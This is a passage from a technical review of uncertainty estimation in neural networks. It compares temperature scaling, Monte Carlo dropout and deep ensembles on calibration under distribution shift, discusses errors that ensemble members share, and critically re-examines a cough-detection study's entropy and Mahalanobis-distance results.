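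Rescaling lowered the UCE on CIFAR-100 from 0.23 to 0.05 for ResNet-101 and from 0.37 to 0.06 for DenseNet-169. On house numbers (SVHN), the calibration error of a ResNet-34, averaged over the classes, fell from 0.024 to 0.015, but its UCE rose from 0.021 to 0.035. Laves and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling can slightly worsen calibration when a network is already well calibrated. A better explanation may be that the probabilities improved and that this improvement raised the UCE. UCE measures predictive entropy, so a low value does not show that the spread is calibrated.

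### Sixteen corruptions at five strengths

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, the best-known test under distribution shift, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared several methods on data that became less and less like the training data. They used LeNet for MNIST digits, a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They rotated or shifted the digits and distorted the photographs with 16 corruptions, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each.

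The study tested dropout throughout the network and dropout before the last layer only. It averaged 128 passes on the photographs. On CIFAR-10, the researchers tuned the dropout rate for log-likelihood on clean validation images. Each deep ensemble had ten networks. The table summarises results on the 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The three ECE figures are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile, so a quarter of the versions had an ECE above the third figure.

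| Method | CIFAR-10: ECE | CIFAR-10: median Brier score | ImageNet: ECE | ImageNet: median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary pass | 0.057, 0.127, 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.057, 0.102, 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022, 0.049, 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.031, 0.072, 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Dropout throughout | 0.021, 0.034, 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.017, 0.043, 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Dropout before last layer | 0.069, 0.136, 0.292 | 0.416 | 0.034, 0.071, 0.123 | 0.723 |
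| Deep ensemble | 0.031, 0.037, 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.022, 0.032, 0.053 | 0.667 |

Dropout throughout the network greatly improved calibration. Its median ECE was about a quarter of the ordinary network's on CIFAR-10 and less than half on ImageNet. It also had a lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile, where the shift did little damage. At the upper quartile, the ensemble had the lower ECE, 0.110 against dropout's 0.174 on CIFAR-10 and 0.053 against 0.109 on ImageNet.

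The ensemble's advantage does not seem to come from having more weights. When Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks, neither calibration nor accuracy improved under medium or strong shift. Five networks gave most of the ensemble's benefit, and dropout gained little from more than about five passes.

On CIFAR-10, calibration depended heavily on where dropout was placed, and dropout just before the last layer was no better calibrated than an ordinary pass. This is a problem for users who add dropout to the end of a pretrained network because it takes the least work. On ImageNet, however, last-layer dropout was calibrated about as well as temperature scaling.

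The ImageNet results also show why the ECE should be reported with a second measure. Dropout throughout the network more than halved the median ECE, but it gave a worse Brier score than a single ordinary pass (0.754 against 0.733) and a worse negative log-likelihood (3.05 against 2.91). The probabilities matched the error rates better but were less informative overall. Ovadia and colleagues did not tune the methods on ImageNet, so a different dropout rate might have avoided the worse scores.

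### Why a temperature from clean data is not enough

Temperature scaling kept the ECE low under mild shift, but the ECE rose quickly as the shift grew stronger. Suppose a network gives clean images a confidence of 0.99 and is right on 95% of them. A temperature of 1.56 lowers the confidence to 0.95, which matches the accuracy. If the network still gives blurred images a confidence of 0.99 but is right on only 70% of them, the same temperature again produces 0.95. The correct temperature would be 5.4, but it can't be determined from the clean validation images.

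Ovadia and colleagues conclude that methods which account for epistemic uncertainty significantly outperform temperature scaling as shift increases. The image results support this well for deep ensembles, but dropout's advantage at the upper quartile on CIFAR-10 was small (0.174 against 0.180 for temperature scaling).

In a test on predicting clicks on online ads, the researchers replaced a growing share of the categories in the data with random ones. Temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. Dropout throughout the network had the lowest median ECE, 0.085, compared with 0.100 for the deep ensemble. So although ensembles are the safer choice for photographs, they are not the best calibrated method on every kind of data.

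*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a more recent study of large pretrained networks for satellite images, confirms the weakness of temperature scaling. Under heavy artificial cloud, one network had an ECE of 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after scaling with a temperature fitted on clear images. Ensembles helped only partly.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested eight tasks with real shifts, such as new scanners and hospitals. Adding a small number of unrelated texture images to those used for fitting the temperature improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, probably because the fit then favours lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. However, it often worsened calibration on familiar images. Ensembles of three networks remained among the most effective methods, and worked best under shift when each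 network had its own temperature, fitted without the textures. The study did not include Monte Carlo dropout, so it does not show whether dropout would add anything to these corrections.

Ensembles have limits too. Seligmann and colleagues tested classifiers on real shifts in data, including photographs from new camera traps and product reviews by new customers. Ensembles of image networks were more accurate and better calibrated than single models. Ensembles of text classifiers that started from the same pretrained network brought almost no benefit, probably because training led all the members to similar solutions. On text, dropout was better calibrated than an ordinary network for product reviews but more overconfident for toxic comments.

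### Confident answers about letters

Ovadia and colleagues gave the MNIST digit classifiers images of letters from the Not-MNIST dataset. No digit class is right for a letter, so there was no accuracy to compare with confidence, and they checked whether the probabilities became less extreme. Most methods remained highly confident. The main exception was a variational network, which was also the best on shifted digits, but the researchers had trouble getting it to work on larger problems such as ImageNet.

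When the CIFAR-10 networks received images of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of any method. But a temperature above 1 also raises the entropy of familiar images, so this does not necessarily make temperature scaling good at spotting unfamiliar ones. Dropout before the last layer did worse than an ordinary forward pass.

High confidence was often misleading in a test with bacterial DNA. The classifiers had learned 10 classes of bacteria, and the test also included sequences from 60 others. Dropout did better than temperature scaling, and the deep ensemble did best, but even the ensemble got fewer than 65% of answers right when its confidence was at least 0.9.

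### When averaging makes calibration worse

Averaging helps only if the network is already overconfident. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, Sharma (2026) trained two networks to sort brain scans into three kinds of tumour and "no tumour". Both classified about 96% of the test scans correctly but were underconfident. The likely reason is label smoothing, a training technique that here set the target probability of the true class to 0.925 instead of 1.

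| Network | ECE, one ordinary pass | ECE, average of 20 passes | ECE, one pass with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.066 | 0.070 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.072 | 0.074 | 0.016 |

The fitted temperature was 0.62 on average, which raises the confidence. Sharma writes that either averaging or fitting a temperature restores calibration, but in the table, averaging left the miscalibration in place and may have made it slightly worse.

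In the same networks, predictive entropy was a good guide to which predictions were wrong. When Sharma set aside the 5% of scans with the highest entropy, which contained about half of all the errors, accuracy on the rest rose to 98%. So a clinic could use the entropy to choose which scans a radiologist should check, but it should not treat the averaged probabilities as the chance that a prediction is right.

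*Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) reports results for a ResNet-18 on 600 test images. Averaging 20 dropout passes instead of using one raised the AUC for detecting fake images from 0.987 to 0.994. But the expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.090 to 0.139, and accuracy at the fixed cut-off fell from 95.3% to 92.7%. The Brier score improved slightly, from 0.045 to 0.043, so whether the probabilities got better depends on the measure.

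Whether dropout or an ensemble gives better calibrated probabilities can also depend on the type of network. *The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026) compared them on noisy heart recordings, using 10 dropout passes and ensembles of four networks. The ensemble had the lower average ECE for one type of network (0.314 against 0.328), and dropout had the lower average for the other (0.210 against 0.222). The order was the same for every type and strength of noise. All four values are too high for either method's probabilities to be safe to use as they are.

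### Object detectors in 2026

Object detectors find objects in an image and classify each one. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) tested dropout on three detectors with COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. The study was for a workshop at CVPR, a computer vision conference. They measured ranking by the share of correct detections among those kept, averaged over every share of detections a user might reject. The table shows the dropout setting that best balanced detection performance and ranking for each detector.

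| Detector | ECE | Accuracy averaged over rejection levels |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.213 | 0.680 |
| YOLOv8x | 0.060 | 0.668 |
| RT-DETRx | 0.088 | 0.726 |

Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8x had almost the same ranking result, but the ECE of Faster R-CNN was more than three times as high. The comparison is rough because the detectors used different confidence thresholds for reporting an object, and the ranking measure depends on how many detections are correct. Every detector in the main results table used dropout, so the table does not show how much dropout changed the calibration.

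The best position for dropout can also differ between calibration and ranking. The supplement to *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* compares dropout in one early layer with dropout in one late layer. For YOLOv8x, the early layer gave slightly better calibration (0.057 against 0.064) but much worse ranking (0.725 against 0.824). For RT-DETRx, the late layer was better on both. Tuning dropout for calibration may therefore make it worse at finding errors.

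Müller and colleagues also tested the detectors on paintings, cartoons, sketches and tattoos of the same kinds of objects. Mean average precision, the standard score for detectors, fell steeply from ordinary photographs to tattoos, but predictive entropy did not always rise accordingly.

| Detector | Precision, photographs | Precision, tattoos | Rise in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270 | 0.064 | 97% |
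| YOLOv8x | 0.499 | 0.156 | 22% |
| RT-DETRx | 0.449 | 0.137 | 33% |

Müller and colleagues suspect that YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx are overconfident under shift. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, since these two detectors treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and the study averages the entropy over all of them. Most classes have a probability near zero for a given object, so they keep the average low even when the detector is unsure about the few plausible ones. The detectors also discard objects below the confidence threshold before the entropy is computed, which removes many of the most doubtful cases. Still, a user who watched only the average entropy of YOLOv8x would see it rise by about a fifth while the detector lost more than two thirds of its precision.

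## Errors on which all the passes agree, and attempts to expose them

Monte Carlo dropout cannot flag a mistake that every pass makes with the same confidence. Dropout passes share most of their mistakes because they all come from one trained network. Separately trained networks share fewer, but they still shared most of their errors in tests on standard image sets. Changing the dropout rate or the number of passes does little to expose these shared errors. Measuring how far an input lies from the training examples looks more promising, although the evidence is still limited.

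### Speech that a detector took for coughs

Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, tested a network that decides whether a recording contains a cough, which a wearable device could use to track a lung disease. The network was a MobileNetV3, a small image classifier, and its input was a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. The researchers left its weights unchanged. It answers "cough" when it estimates the probability of a cough to be at least 0.70. The recordings came from Coswara, a collection that volunteers recorded on their own devices. The researchers used half of the recordings for tuning and the other 12,161 for testing, of which 2,704 were labelled as coughs.

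The detector was right on 78.2% of the test recordings, but only 50.6% of its cough detections were correct. The reported percentages imply about 2,186 false alarms and 465 missed coughs. One person listened to 186 of the false alarms and found that 61% were speech, mostly people saying letters or counting, and 9% contained no sound. A cough appears on a spectrogram as a short burst across many frequencies, and a sharply spoken letter can look much the same. Among 176 missed coughs, 30% were clear, ordinary coughs. In 12.5% the listener heard no cough, so some of these recordings may have been mislabeled.

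Solkhan and colleagues then ran 20 dropout passes per recording. Predictive entropy averaged 0.451 on wrong answers and 0.571 on right ones, whereas a useful uncertainty score would be higher on wrong answers. When they kept only the half of the recordings with the lowest entropy, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 60.4%. They conclude that the network is consistently confident in its false alarms, so its predictions for them vary little between passes.

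The inverted score was predictive entropy, which includes the uncertainty within each pass. Mutual information, which measures only disagreement between passes, was close to zero for both right and wrong answers, and Solkhan and colleagues did not use it to reject anything. The variance across passes is also near zero when mutual information is, so it was uninformative rather than inverted. Very small values can still rank errors, but the study gives no AUROC for them.

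### Checking the inverted entropy

The inversion is hard to reconcile with the study's other results. Temperature scaling ranked the same recordings much better. With rescaled probabilities, the most certain half was over 11 percentage points more accurate than the baseline. If the baseline is the 78.2% accuracy for all recordings, that half was over 89% accurate.

Temperature scaling cannot change how two-class predictions rank by confidence, because it divides the difference between the two logits by the same positive number for every recording. The most certain half of the recordings therefore stays the same. The dropout average closely followed the ordinary pass, so ranking by it should have selected nearly the same half.

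Solkhan and colleagues also changed the decision threshold, from 0.70 to 0.54. The new threshold is stricter, because at their temperature of 8.57, a rescaled probability of 0.54 corresponds to an original probability of 0.80. The table shows the effect on the test recordings, with the first column reconstructed from the reported percentages.

| Outcome | Original threshold of 0.70 | New threshold, equal to 0.80 before rescaling |
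|---|---|---|
| Coughs detected | 2,239 | 1,899 |
| False alarms | 2,186 | 1,269 |
| Coughs missed | 465 | 805 |
| Other sounds correctly rejected | 7,271 | 8,188 |

The stricter threshold turned 917 false alarms into right answers. Even if all of them had been in the most certain half, accuracy there would have risen from 60.4% to only 75.5%, so the threshold cannot explain a figure above 89%.

The original threshold may explain a small part of the inversion. Entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5, but the detector's output switches from "not a cough" to "cough" at 0.70. Between 0.70 and 0.80 the output was "cough", and it was wrong 73% of the time. Between 0.5 and 0.70 the entropy is higher, but the output was "not a cough", which was probably right more often.

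That cannot account for the whole drop. At 60.4% accuracy, the most certain half contained about 2,408 errors. Only 1,734 errors lie outside the range from 0.70 to 0.80 (1,269 false alarms above it and 465 missed coughs), so the most certain half must have included hundreds of answers with a confidence of 0.80 or less. Every answer in the other half would have been at least as uncertain, so the average confidence across both halves could be at most 0.90, but the study's calibration figures imply an average of 0.947.

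The entropies have the same problem. With two classes, an average confidence of 0.947 allows an average entropy of at most 0.21, far below both 0.451 and 0.571, so the entropies seem to come from different probabilities than the confidences. The answers may also have been sorted in reverse. That could explain why the rejected half was right about 96% of the time, as one might expect of the most certain half, but not why the average entropy was lower for wrong answers.

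The claim that entropy was inverted needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The near-zero disagreement is more believable because it fits the close match between the dropout average and the ordinary pass. However, it may depend on how dropout was applied, since a low rate near the output would keep disagreement small on any recording. The paper does not give the dropout rate or say which layers had dropout.

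### Why the passes make the same mistakes

Every dropout pass uses features that the full network learned from the same training data. If that data contained few examples of people saying letters, the network may not have learned to tell a spoken letter from a cough. It could instead rely on a shortcut, such as treating any short, loud burst as a cough. Switching off some units does not add the missing examples, and the rest of the network still uses the shortcut.

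A shortcut that many units share is especially hard for dropout to disturb. Suppose 100 units in the last hidden layer respond to a loud burst, and each adds 0.05 to the amount by which the logit for "cough" exceeds the logit for "not a cough". The total is 5, which gives "cough" a probability of 0.993. With a dropout rate of 0.2 and the usual rescaling of the surviving units, the total has a standard deviation of only 0.25 across passes, so almost every pass gives "cough" a probability between 0.989 and 0.996.

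If four units added 1.25 each instead, the total would still be 5, but its standard deviation would be 1.25, and some passes would output about 0.92 or lower. Dropout training discourages reliance on a few units, so it probably makes the first arrangement more likely. That arrangement helps accuracy when the shared feature is right but hides the error when the feature is misleading.

### How much dropout passes differ from one another

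In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared the variation that dropout produces with the variation between separately trained networks. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, then applied dropout to the trained networks at various rates. On a map that places similar sets of predictions close together, the dropout versions of each network stayed near the original, while separately trained networks were far apart.

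A higher dropout rate can make the passes disagree more, but it also makes each of them less accurate. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted disagreement against accuracy. Separately trained networks gave a better trade-off between the two than dropout did, and their advantage grew with harder problems and more powerful networks.

*RBUE* (2021) reports that two separately trained ResNet-18 networks gave different labels to 4.3% of the test inputs on average. Two dropout passes differed on 1.4% at a dropout rate of 0.5 and on 0.9% at a rate of 0.2.

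For finding errors, what matters is whether the members of an ensemble are wrong on the same inputs. Zhang, Gao and Sabuncu (2021), in *Ex uno plures*, measured this with inter-rater agreement, which is 1 if the members are always right or wrong together and 0 if their errors are independent. If a member has an error rate $e$ and the agreement is $\kappa$, then

$$P(\text{second member wrong} \mid \text{first member wrong}) = e + \kappa(1-e)$$

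The table applies this formula to their results for a ResNet-18, with 30 dropout passes and deep ensembles of five networks.

| Dataset | Members | Error rate of one member | Agreement | Chance that a second member is wrong if the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout passes | 6.6% | 0.708 | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | Separately trained networks | 6.6% | 0.581 | 61% |
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout passes | 28.7% | 0.776 | 84% |
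| CIFAR-100 | Separately trained networks | 27.3% | 0.652 | 75% |

Dropout passes clearly share more errors than separately trained networks do, but separately trained networks also share many. When one of two such networks is wrong about a CIFAR-10 image, the other is wrong too 61% of the time, compared with 6.6% if their errors were independent. This may be why deep ensembles ranked errors only slightly better than dropout did in the tests by Fellaji and colleagues.

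To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues randomly divided one network's weights into five non-overlapping sets and trained each as a separate small network. Agreement fell to 0.597 on CIFAR-10 and 0.655 on CIFAR-100, almost the same as for full networks trained separately. The extra agreement between dropout passes therefore seems to come from shared weights and joint training. The remaining agreement must have other causes, such as the training data, the network design or images that are hard for any network.

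### Separately trained networks can be wrong together

When two networks misclassify an image differently, their disagreement can warn of the error. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) measured how often this happens in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, using ResNets trained from different random starts on half of the CIFAR-10 training images. On average, two networks gave the same wrong class to 10.5% of the test images and different wrong classes to 8.1%. When both were wrong, they therefore agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 11% expected if they had chosen at random among the nine wrong classes.

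Hepburn and colleagues also tested networks from a single "basin", a region of weight settings in which the loss stays low along the straight line between any two networks. These networks gave the same wrong class on 19.7% of the images and different wrong classes on 4.5%, so they agreed on 81% of their joint errors. The study did not test dropout, but dropout passes also vary around a single solution.

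Agreement is weaker reassurance when the inputs differ from the training data. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) reports on three classifiers that detect faults in machine bearings, tested under operating conditions absent from their training data. All three agreed on 1,655 of 5,859 cases, and were wrong in 28.7% of them. Answers on which exactly two agreed were wrong 72.9% of the time, so disagreement was still informative. Checking every case without full agreement would have found 86% of the errors, but would have meant checking 72% of the cases.

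Disagreement can also stop tracking error away from the training data, where users need it most. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five networks, trained from different random starts, that predict how an environment will change. The rank correlation between their disagreement and their prediction errors was 0.678 in situations like those in the intended task, but only 0.027 when random actions led to less familiar situations.

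In a car-crash simulation, ten networks made the same mistake at one point on a bumper. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) reports that the true value lay within two standard deviations of their average for only 5% of the crash. Nine of the ten networks had almost identical errors on the test data as a whole, between 2.45% and 2.50%, but this similarity gave little indication of their accuracy at that point. Like the environment predictors, these networks predict numbers, not classes, but classifiers can share errors in the same way.

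Large language models also share errors in classification. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge the quality of answers. Two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even models from different developers often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often.

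### What disagreement can and cannot reveal

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides the avoidable part of a network's loss into a part that an ensemble can detect and a part that it cannot. The detectable part is the reduction in loss from averaging the members' predictions. Suppose the true class is certain, and two networks each give it a probability of 0.1. Their average loss is 2.30, and so is the loss of their averaged prediction. The networks share the whole error, so their disagreement, measured this way, is zero.

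Suppose one of two networks gives the true class a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.9. Their average loss is 1.20, but the averaged probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. The difference of 0.51 is the part of the average loss that their disagreement reveals. The remaining 0.69 is also error, and adding more networks that behave like these two would not remove it.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared language models of different sizes and found that both disagreement and shared error shrink as models grow, but shared error shrinks faster. Ensembles of larger models therefore reveal a larger share of the avoidable loss, although the exact share depends on an uncertain estimate of the unavoidable loss.

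They also measured the effect of training members together for part of the time. In a family of small models that predict text character by character, they trained one model up to some point and then continued it several times with the data in different orders. If $s$ is the shared fraction of training, the share of disagreement lost is approximately

$$0.857\, s^{0.445}$$

Sharing the first half of training removes about 63% of the disagreement, and sharing the first 90% removes about 82%. Monte Carlo dropout is a different procedure, so the formula does not predict its spread. But its passes share all of their training, so a large loss of diversity is unsurprising.

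This matters for deep ensembles because people now often adapt a large pretrained network instead of training one from scratch. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that training and running several large networks can take too much computation. Adapting one pretrained network several times takes less, but the copies share most of their training. Seligmann and colleagues found almost no benefit from such ensembles on text.

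Even when networks are trained fully separately, their disagreement may not measure what they have not learned. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that when the training objective leaves only one solution, the networks converge on it and their disagreement vanishes, even if the solution is wrong. When the objective leaves some weights undetermined, those weights keep their random starting values. In the paper's linear example, doubling the scale of those values quadruples the variance between networks, with no change in the data. The starting scale then plays much the same role as the dropout rate in Monte Carlo dropout.

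Deep ensembles remain the better choice when the extra computation is acceptable. Their members shared fewer errors than dropout passes did in the image tests, the predictions of Djupskås and colleagues' regression networks diverged where data were missing, and ensembles were usually better calibrated under shift. A 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still ranks them first among the standard methods, but notes that their advantage shrinks when the single networks are well calibrated.

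### More passes and other dropout layers

Extra passes make the estimate of the spread more precise, but they don't make the spread larger. If all the thinned networks give "cough" a probability near 0.99, the spread will be near zero with 20 passes or 1,000. More passes do help to detect rare differences between the networks. If 1% of the thinned networks give a different answer, 20 passes have an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and 100 passes have a 63% chance. But one such pass among 100 hardly changes the average or the variance. Zhang and colleagues found that 30 passes were enough for dropout to reach its best results.

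Changing what dropout removes can have a larger effect. In a convolutional network, neighbouring units often carry nearly the same information, so removing one changes little. *Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout* (2019) compared ordinary dropout with versions that remove blocks of neighbouring units, whole channels or whole layers. At a dropout rate of 0.1, all of these versions made the passes differ more. On CIFAR-10, passes that skipped whole layers differed even more than the members of a deep ensemble. The network has to be trained with the chosen version, so this approach loses the convenience of using an existing network.

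Dropout near the output is probably least likely to expose a mistake that all the passes share. *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (2020) tested a related design, in which several output layers shared one network. The output layers made nearly identical predictions on all test points. Predictions varied more in designs that shared less of the network.

Making the passes more varied does not guarantee that they will disagree on wrong answers. A thinned network can differ from the others because it ignores a misleading feature or because it has lost a useful one. In the second case, the spread also grows on inputs that the full network classifies correctly. A larger average spread is therefore not evidence of better error detection. To see which effect dominates, a user can compare the AUROC for detecting errors before and after increasing the variety.

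### Choosing a dropout rate for each input

Concrete Dropout learns one rate per layer during training. Zeevi, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-In*, instead adjust the rate of each layer for every new input, using a network that is already trained. Their algorithm works through the layers in order:

1. Apply dropout to the layer's output at a starting rate.
2. Estimate how much information about the original output is lost.
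3. Lower the rate if the loss is above a chosen limit, and raise it if the loss is below.
4. Repeat until the loss is close to the limit, or stop after 30 rounds.

The adjusted rates then stay fixed during the usual dropout passes. The algorithm needs no labels, and in the study the adjustment took up to 0.70 seconds per image for classification.

Zeevi and colleagues tested Rate-In on three sets of medical images, using a ResNet-18 with dropout added after each residual block, the network's basic unit. The table shows accuracy, with the area under the accuracy–rejection curve in brackets. This area is the average accuracy of the predictions kept as a user rejects more of the uncertain ones. The value heading each column is both the fixed dropout rate and Rate-In's limit on the information lost.

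| Images | Accuracy without dropout | Rate-In, 0.05 | Fixed rate, 0.05 | Rate-In, 0.20 | Fixed rate, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cells | 0.68 | 0.68 (0.84) | 0.53 (0.67) | 0.48 (0.59) | 0.09 (0.25) |
| Bowel tissue | 0.90 | 0.90 (0.98) | 0.87 (0.96) | 0.75 (0.91) | 0.41 (0.56) |
| Blood cells | 0.97 | 0.96 (0.99) | 0.95 (0.99) | 0.82 (0.92) | 0.58 (0.75) |

Rate-In is clearly better than a fixed dropout rate here, but mainly because it reduces accuracy less. At a fixed rate of 0.20, the network classified only 9% of the kidney cells correctly, worse than guessing among eight classes. The area under the curve also rises with accuracy, so it does not show how much the uncertainty scores improved. On the bowel images at a rate of 0.05, rejection added 0.08 to accuracy with Rate-In and 0.09 with the fixed rate.

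The study compares Rate-In only with other ways of setting dropout rates, not with the ordinary softmax score or a deep ensemble. It also gives little reason to expect Rate-In to help with errors that all the passes share. The algorithm controls how much of a layer's output survives, but it cannot detect whether that output is misleading. If speech strongly activates a network's cough features, Rate-In can preserve those features just as well as it would for a real cough.

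### Training against confident errors

Another approach is to change how the network is trained. In *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) add predictive entropy to the usual classification loss to try to raise the entropy of wrong predictions and lower that of right ones.

The formula in the paper does not do that. It adds the entropy of every pass to the loss, whether the answer is right or wrong, so it penalises uncertainty even when the network is wrong. Suppose a network with two classes gives the true class a probability of 0.1 in each of 20 passes. The classification loss is 2.30 and the entropies add up to 6.50, for a total of 8.80. If the network instead gave both classes 0.5, the classification loss would fall to 0.69, but the entropies would add up to 13.86, for a total of 14.55. The confident error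 therefore has the lower loss under the printed formula, though the code may differ.

The extra term seems to have little effect. Asgharnezhad and colleagues measure "uncertainty accuracy", the share of predictions that are either right with low entropy or wrong with high entropy. On heart scans, the term alone raised this share from 95.3% to 95.4% for one network, 94.3% to 94.8% for another and 91.6% to 93.8% for a third, but the calibration error rose for two of the three. On photographs of cats and dogs, uncertainty accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

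Searching for better dropout rates and layer sizes helped more. For the second network, uncertainty accuracy on the heart scans rose to between 98.2% and 98.5%. But ordinary accuracy also rose, from 97.1% to between 98.3% and 98.6%, and a high uncertainty accuracy is easier to reach when there are fewer errors. Uncertainty accuracy also doesn't show how many of the remaining errors had low uncertainty.

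Even a penalty that targeted confident errors could act only on mistakes the network makes during training, which ordinary classification loss already penalizes heavily. If the training data contain no spoken letters, neither the penalty nor the ordinary loss affects how confidently the network classifies them as coughs.

### Measuring how far a sound is from known coughs

The strongest result in the cough study came from a score that doesn't use the class probabilities. Solkhan and colleagues took the features from the layer before the output and calculated their mean and covariance for correctly detected coughs in the tuning half. The score was each test recording's Mahalanobis distance from that mean.

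The average distance was 44.7 for correct detections and 63.4 for false alarms. Among the 3,168 recordings that the detector called coughs at the stricter threshold, distance separated false alarms from real coughs with an AUROC of 0.86. Distance also helped to find missed coughs, since recordings called "not a cough" were more likely to be coughs if they were closer to the known coughs (AUROC 0.82).

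This can work because the last layer reduces many features to two logits. A spoken letter may share the features that push the answer towards "cough" and still differ from coughs in features to which the last layer gives little weight. All the dropout passes may then agree on "cough" even though the distance is large. In an extreme case from the reviewed recordings, the detector confidently called silence a cough, but the distance was very large.

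A cutoff that kept 90% of the correct detections removed 65% of the false alarms and raised the share of detections that were correct from 59.9% to 79.5%. Keeping 98% of the correct detections removed 39% of the false alarms. Solkhan and colleagues set these cutoffs using the labelled test data, so the figures show what a well-chosen cutoff could achieve rather than what a user would get.

A rough comparison favours distance over the detector's ordinary confidence, though the study does not report the AUROC of that confidence on the same detections. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 kept 85% of the correct detections and removed 42% of the false alarms. Among the remaining detections, a distance cutoff that again kept 85% of the correct ones removed 76% of the false alarms.

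Choosing the cutoff in advance failed. A cutoff of 39.5 gave the best F1 score on the tuning half, 82.0%. F1 is high only if most detections are correct and few coughs are missed. The same cutoff gave only 34.3% on the test half because it rejected most of the real coughs. Solkhan and colleagues conclude that such cutoffs do not transfer, even between two halves of one dataset.

A less discouraging explanation is that they chose the cutoff on the same coughs that they had used to calculate the average and covariance. Those coughs are bound to look close. With $d$ features and $n$ coughs, the average squared distance of the coughs used in the calculation is about $d$. For new coughs of the same kind, if the features are normally distributed, it is about

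$$\frac{d\,n}{n-d}$$

The paper gives neither $d$ nor $n$, but the large version of MobileNetV3 computes 960 features before its final layers, and the test half had 1,899 correct detections. With $d = 960$ and $n = 1{,}900$, the typical distance is 31 for the coughs used in the calculation and 44 for new ones. The study reports averages of 30.8 and 44.7. The match suggests that the cutoff failed because there were too few coughs for so many features, not because the recordings in the two halves differed.

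If so, the user can set aside a third group of labelled recordings, not used for the average or covariance, and choose the cutoff on those. Using fewer features or collecting more coughs would bring the two typical distances closer together. A different microphone or a noisier home could still shift the distances, and a random split of one collection cannot test for that.

Distance-based scores also depend on what the network has learned to represent. They cannot separate a spoken letter from a cough if both produce nearly the same features. In Ray's comparison, the Mahalanobis score did poorly on unfamiliar images. In the cough study, the list of errors may be as useful as any score. Solkhan and colleagues propose retraining the detector on more speech, which would address the likely cause of most false alarms instead of filtering them out afterwards.
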